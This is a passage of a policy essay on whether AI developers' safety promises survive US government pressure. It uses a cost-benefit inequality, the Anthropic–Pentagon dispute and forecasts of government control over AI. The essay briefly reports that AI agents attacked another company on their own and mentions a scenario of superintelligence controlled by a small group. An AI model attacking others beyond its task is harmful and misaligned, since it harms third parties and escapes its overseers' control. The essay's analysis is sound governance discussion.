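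Congress would probably include a national security exception in the sentence, and the president would probably decide when it applied. Lau and colleagues think it is unclear what the incoming Democratic majorities will do about AI, and expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

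## How credible are the promises under state pressure, and should they hold?

No statute, charter or contract reliably protects a promise to pause training or withhold a model, so a developer under pressure from Washington would keep its promise mainly if it had good reasons to. A promise is credible when the developer would be worse off breaking it than keeping it, and a simple inequality can show how government pressure changes that comparison.

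### When is it worth refusing?

Suppose the Pentagon asks the developer in the running example for its withheld biology model and threatens to punish the company if it refuses. The developer has publicly promised, as Anthropic did until February 2026, to pause development and deployment until its safeguards are adequate. It has reason to refuse if

L + G < B + H

- L is the loss it expects from refusing: the cost of the punishment, multiplied by the chance that officials impose it and the courts let it stand.
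- G is what it would gain by complying, such as a contract.
- B is the cost of breaking its promise, including lost trust and staff who resign.
- H is the harm it avoids by refusing, as the developer itself values it. This is the damage the model might do in the Pentagon's hands, or after leaking from there, multiplied by the chance that a refusal really prevents that damage.

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. All amounts are in billions of dollars. The punishment for refusing would cost the developer 10 and has a 50 percent chance of happening, so L is 5. Refusing would also lose a contract worth 1, which brings its total cost to 6. Complying would break the promise, at a cost of 3. The developer puts the possible damage at 5 and thinks a refusal has an 80 percent chance of preventing it, so H is 4 and the total cost of complying is 7. The developer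 therefore narrowly refuses.

| Situation | L | G | B | H | Comparison | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 < 7 | Refuses |
| It has already dropped its promise | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 > 4.5 | Complies |
| It expects a court to block the punishment | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 < 7 | Refuses |
| A court has upheld a similar punishment | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 > 7 | Complies |
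| A rival will supply a comparable model | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 > 4 | Complies |
| A rival will supply one, and officials lose interest in punishing anyone | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 < 4 | Refuses |

Dropping the promise changes the decision even though the model is just as dangerous. The remaining 0.5 represents the embarrassment of supplying a model the company had called unsafe. But the promise matters only in close cases. If the punishment would cost 30 billion dollars, L would be 15, and the developer would comply with or without a promise.

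In this example, a likely injunction affects the developer's decision to refuse more than the promise does. Once L falls to 2, the developer would refuse even after dropping its promise. Of the two rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation, Judge Lin's injunction lowers the loss a developer should expect, while the D.C. Circuit's decision raises it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, before either ruling.

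If a rival is willing to supply a comparable model, the developer's refusal prevents little harm, so H falls to 1. A rival could also make officials less eager to punish anyone. If that halves the chance of punishment, the developer refuses again, but only because refusing has become less risky. A developer couldn't count on that lower risk. In February the Pentagon had OpenAI ready to replace Anthropic and punished Anthropic anyway, though that dispute was about usage restrictions.

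The inequality also hides some differences between a government and an ordinary customer. B is probably smaller when a government applies the pressure. A company that released a dangerous model for profit would look greedy, whereas one that gave it to the Pentagon under threat could say it had no real choice, and many people would sympathize. Officials can also lower H by persuading the developer that a hostile state is about to have the same model. The developer may then conclude that refusing would do more harm than good, which would make H negative.

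Finally, the inequality applies to a company that is free to choose, as it is when it faces requests or threats, or while a dispute is before the courts. Once a court has upheld a DPA order, refusing is a crime, and no plausible value of B would make the company's promise credible.

### Doubts about the promise itself

Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even before it dropped the commitment. But they thought the commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because a company that broke it could expect public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. This is B in the inequality. They did not think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would provoke the same reaction.

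They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

Their reasoning about competitors also applies to governments. If a developer expects to hand over a withheld model when the Pentagon insists, saying so now would be more honest than letting readers assume otherwise. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify what the company would do.

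Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, is more skeptical still. He doesn't believe that any frontier developer will slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and he says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thinks such policies work because a company that has publicly set itself a target will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons. He argues that this target was difficult but achievable, while the requirements for more capable models were unachievable, and he says he therefore felt pressure to conclude that no model had crossed the threshold.

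Karnofsky describes how a developer could avoid most of the penalty for breaking a promise by deciding that the promise doesn't apply. The Pentagon would encourage this if it wanted to get a model quietly, for instance by helping the developer conclude that its safeguards were good enough for a government user.

Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust himself to define them well enough to commit in advance. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and would help its rivals raise money and hire.

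Critics of the change reply that the old text read as unconditional, that Anthropic's staff had defended it that way, and that some people chose where to work partly because of it. They also argue that a company has not really made a promise if it can rewrite it whenever it becomes hard to keep. Williams and Freund report that some people now trust Anthropic's commitments less, and agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

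Karnofsky answers that "anytime" is the wrong word, because the rewrite took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. That is a fair reply for a planned revision, but it is less reassuring about an emergency, because the company has since shown that it can put smaller revisions into force every few weeks.

The critics' loss of trust can also weaken later promises, because the people who would punish a broken promise are mostly those who believed it. If they stop believing, B is smaller for the next promise, and officials who want a model have less to overcome.

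### Competitors and governments are different threats

Nearly all of this debate concerns competitors. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a harsher version of the same complaint. They note that both companies' founders claimed their laboratories, unlike Google or Meta, could be trusted to develop AI in humanity's interest, and argue that market incentives co-opted each company in turn. Their evidence is about investors and has little to do with the military.

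A developer that pauses while its rivals continue gradually loses customers and its research lead, and it can resume whenever those losses become too great. A government, by contrast, can impose a large loss on a fixed date, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do at 5 p.m. on 27 February. With a valid order, it can also take the decision away from the company.

A remedy for competitive pressure can make government compulsion more likely. If every American developer paused together, none would fall behind another, so the collective-action problem that led Anthropic to drop its commitment would be much smaller. But the Pentagon would then have nowhere else to buy a comparable model, and more reason to compel one of the developers.

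Anthropic's remaining firm promises have the same problem. One of them applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, which is when a pause would cost it the least commercially. Karnofsky similarly says that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. For a government, though, this is the worst time for Anthropic to stop, because nobody else can supply the model, so officials would have the most reason to make Anthropic break its firmest promise.

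There is more evidence that competition can lead developers to abandon these promises than that government pressure can. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and gave competition as the main reason. There is no known equivalent involving a government, and in the closest case, a dispute over usage restrictions, the developer refused to comply. This doesn't show that the promises are safer from governments than from rivals, because no government is known to have tested one.

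### A threat can work without an order

The lack of a public test may be misleading. Two days before Hegseth's deadline, Rozenshtein argued that the defense secretary needed only to make the threat credible enough to change behavior, not to win in court. He suggested that the legal uncertainty might be the point, and cited Baker's observation that an unused power can still give officials leverage.

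The invented numbers show why uncertainty helps the government. In the starting case, the developer refuses as long as it thinks the chance of punishment is below 60 percent. If it has already dropped its promise, that threshold falls to 35 percent. Officials can therefore get compliance without a strong legal case if the punishment is large enough that even a moderate chance of it outweighs the developer's reasons to refuse.

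Anthropic's refusal in February counts against Rozenshtein's prediction, at least for that company. He also noted reports that other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work. Outsiders to those negotiations can't tell whether these companies agreed because they feared the consequences of refusing or because they had no objection.

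Judging promises by the public record is a general problem because refusals are likely to be overrepresented among the known cases. A developer that resists a threat may end up in court, where a judge sets out the emails, whereas giving in leaves no order or lawsuit, and both sides may prefer to say nothing.

### What forecasters expected of the government

Some forecasters thought that promises like these would soon be irrelevant because the government would take over the most important decisions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 in "IV. The Project," a section of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work.

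Aschenbrenner thought the companies might become defense contractors like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in a joint venture with the state, rather than being seized by force. He thought they would merge their efforts "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks. He expected this to follow a frightening demonstration, such as a model that could help novices make biological weapons or hack critical systems by itself, or perhaps the discovery that China had infiltrated the laboratories.

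He was also skeptical of developers' safety promises. He didn't know whether people could trust them with their lives, and feared that competition would push companies to race. In his account, a government chain of command would decide whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous safety tests, weighing the delay against intelligence that China was racing ahead. A company's pause commitment would have no role in that decision.

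AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, has two endings. In the one where the United States slows down, the government centralizes computing power and combines the leading AI projects, which gives the fictional company OpenBrain more resources. Outside researchers help make its systems safe. The slowdown works because the state takes part, but it leads to a superintelligence that answers to a small group of company leaders and officials, which the forecasters treat as a danger in itself.

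Such a takeover would need legal authority, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests the DPA might provide. It also cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Other researchers thought this picture was too dramatic. They expected what they called soft nationalization, in which the government would gradually tighten its control as its security worries grew. They argued that buying out or seizing companies worth trillions of dollars would be impractical, would face fierce legal and political resistance, and would sacrifice the competition that had put American AI ahead. The government could instead choose from many other measures. Milder ones included reporting rules and inspections, while stronger ones included government approval of customers,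 officials on company boards and prior approval of large training runs. Full nationalization would be a last resort.

So far, events in 2026 look much more like soft nationalization. The frightening demonstrations came roughly when Aschenbrenner expected them: models were unusually good at hacking, and agents attacked another company on their own. The government responded by screening some companies' early customers and, in June, by forcing two of Anthropic's models offline. Rasser (2026) says in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models stayed offline worldwide for 18 days.

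The June executive order, which disclaimed any licensing power, is also evidence against a direct takeover for now. Three days after signing it, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). That would have been a large step toward public ownership, but by September a senior Pentagon official was publicly arguing against it.

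Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* describes the pattern well. Officials act hastily and often partly reverse their decisions, but some of the changes usually remain, and each time the state ends up with a little more control. He thinks this will continue whatever anyone wants, because the security risks are real.

It's too early to dismiss the more dramatic forecasts. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still one or two years away, and the central events of AI 2027 lie in the coming year. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that full state control in either country depends on how its leaders perceive the risk and on leaps in AI development, both of which could change suddenly. Proposals for more control are also still appearing. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued that Washington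 should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

The two kinds of forecast have different implications for a developer's promise. If the government took over AI development, the developer would no longer decide when to pause, and its framework would no longer apply. If control keeps tightening gradually, the developer keeps its framework but increasingly depends on officials' goodwill. Officials who approve its early customers could let it know that its next product would be approved faster if it were more helpful about the model it was withholding. That would raise L without any order, so the developer might have nothing to challenge in court.

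Not all the forecasters expected a government to push for speed, and in 2026 it mostly didn't. A state with this much influence could also hold a developer to its promise, or impose a pause the developer had decided against.

### The case for yielding to an elected government

Whether the promises should hold is a separate question from whether they will, because a developer might keep a promise it ought to break.

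The Pentagon's Emil Michael called Anthropic's position in the February dispute "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said that Congress writes the bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that the Pentagon would not let one company dictate further policies. Lee and colleagues criticize the government's methods but think this argument has substance. Private companies don't normally decide what the military may lawfully do. Congress, the courts and the chain of command hold the military accountable, and voters can replace the people at the top.

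Aschenbrenner goes further. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon there is, at least at first, and thinks it would be radical to leave it to a chief executive. Countries don't keep their governments' nuclear weapons in check by letting companies build their own. He trusts elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders because those checks have lasted for centuries, whereas he says AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days.

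Schneier and Sanders would add that the companies now serve their investors. If so, a developer that refuses the Pentagon may not be speaking for the public, even when it claims to be.

Michael's argument is strongest when Congress has decided the question. In February it had not. The demand for "any lawful use" terms came from Hegseth's own memorandum, so by Michael's standard the Pentagon was also making policy beyond what Congress had passed. An order under the DPA would have more democratic authority because Congress passed that law. But lawyers disagree about whether the 1950 statute covers a model the developer has never sold, and relying on a doubtful reading would weaken that authority.

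The argument also applies differently to a withheld model. Unlike Anthropic in February, a developer that sells a model to nobody sets no rules for the military and claims only the ordinary freedom not to sell something. But withholding can have a larger effect, because Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon free to use Claude for almost everything else, while withholding a model denies the Pentagon every use, including purely defensive ones. If no rival had a comparable model, one company's decision would determine whether the country had that capability.

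### The case for refusing to supply an unsafe model

The developer's best argument is that it knows the model. Lee and colleagues describe Dario Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons as an engineering judgment about reliability. Elected officials may have the authority to fight a war, but that authority doesn't make a faulty system work. If a company's engineers believe that a model could behave unpredictably or help spread a pathogen, it would be irresponsible to hand it over simply because the customer is a government.

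A developer's refusal can also protect people who cannot vote in American elections. An engineered pathogen that escaped from a Pentagon program would spread to other countries, so American voters would be accepting a risk on behalf of people abroad.

Leicht also warns that trusting the state blindly would lead to a dangerous concentration of power that would be hard to undo, with frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. Many of the usual democratic checks work poorly when an order is classified, so a company that can refuse, even temporarily, is one of the few parties outside the government able to object.

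These arguments have limits. A developer is an expert on how its model behaves, but knows much less about whether a hostile state is about to use a similar one. Even on safety, its judgment that a model is unsafe may be a cautious guess, because tests for biological risk have often been ambiguous. A company allowed to refuse on safety grounds may also refuse for other reasons and claim that safety is the reason.

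Lee and colleagues report a compromise from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He accepted that the government could stop buying from Anthropic and even insist on removing Claude from its supply chain, but he objected to it going further and trying to destroy the company. On this view, either side may refuse to do business with the other without being ruined for it. This works well when the government has other suppliers, but it doesn't help in the hardest case, where there are none and officials believe they need the model.

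The developer can better judge what the model might do, while the government can better judge whether the country's need justifies the risk, and has the right to make that judgment if the law grants it. Government requests and threats aren't legally binding, so a developer that believes its model is unsafe has good reason to refuse them. It also has good reason to contest a doubtful order before delivering anything, since it can't get model weights back.

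It is much harder to defend a company that keeps refusing after courts have upheld an order that Congress clearly authorized. That would be civil disobedience by a corporation, and few people would want every defense contractor to claim the same right. The company's engineers could still resign, and its executives could tell the public, within the limits of secrecy law, why they thought the order was a mistake.

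### Should Congress decide?

Several commentators think Congress should settle these questions, rather than the Pentagon or the companies. A week before Hegseth's deadline, Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objected that the two sides were making the rules for military AI through ad hoc haggling. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, agreed that Congress should decide. Michael's remark also supports them, since he justified the Pentagon's position by pointing to what Congress had passed.

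A later article in Lawfare calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement law was never designed to settle the questions now left to it. A contract binds only the parties who sign it. OpenAI announced changes to key terms of its own Pentagon deal on social media after a public backlash, a strange process for setting limits on military power in a democracy.

Congress also has a better claim than either side to make difficult trade-offs, because its members represent people who disagree about them. It can hold hearings, take classified evidence and write rules that apply to every developer. Such rules would remove one of the developer's biggest worries, that a rival will accept terms it has refused.

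O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews this year's bills on safeguards for military AI, after reports that the armed forces had used it in targeting.

Neither deals with a withheld model, but O'Keefe's approach could extend to one. Congress could require the president to get its approval, or that of a few cleared members in an emergency, before compelling a developer to deliver an unreleased model. The developer could then present its safety evidence to someone outside the executive branch.

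Frightened lawmakers might approve the transfer of a dangerous model within hours. Their approval would make the order more legitimate and weaken the developer's case for continuing to resist, but the developer's best argument, that the model is unsafe, would still be true. Until Congress requires such approval, the president can issue the order under the existing Act, and the developer has to persuade a judge to stop it.
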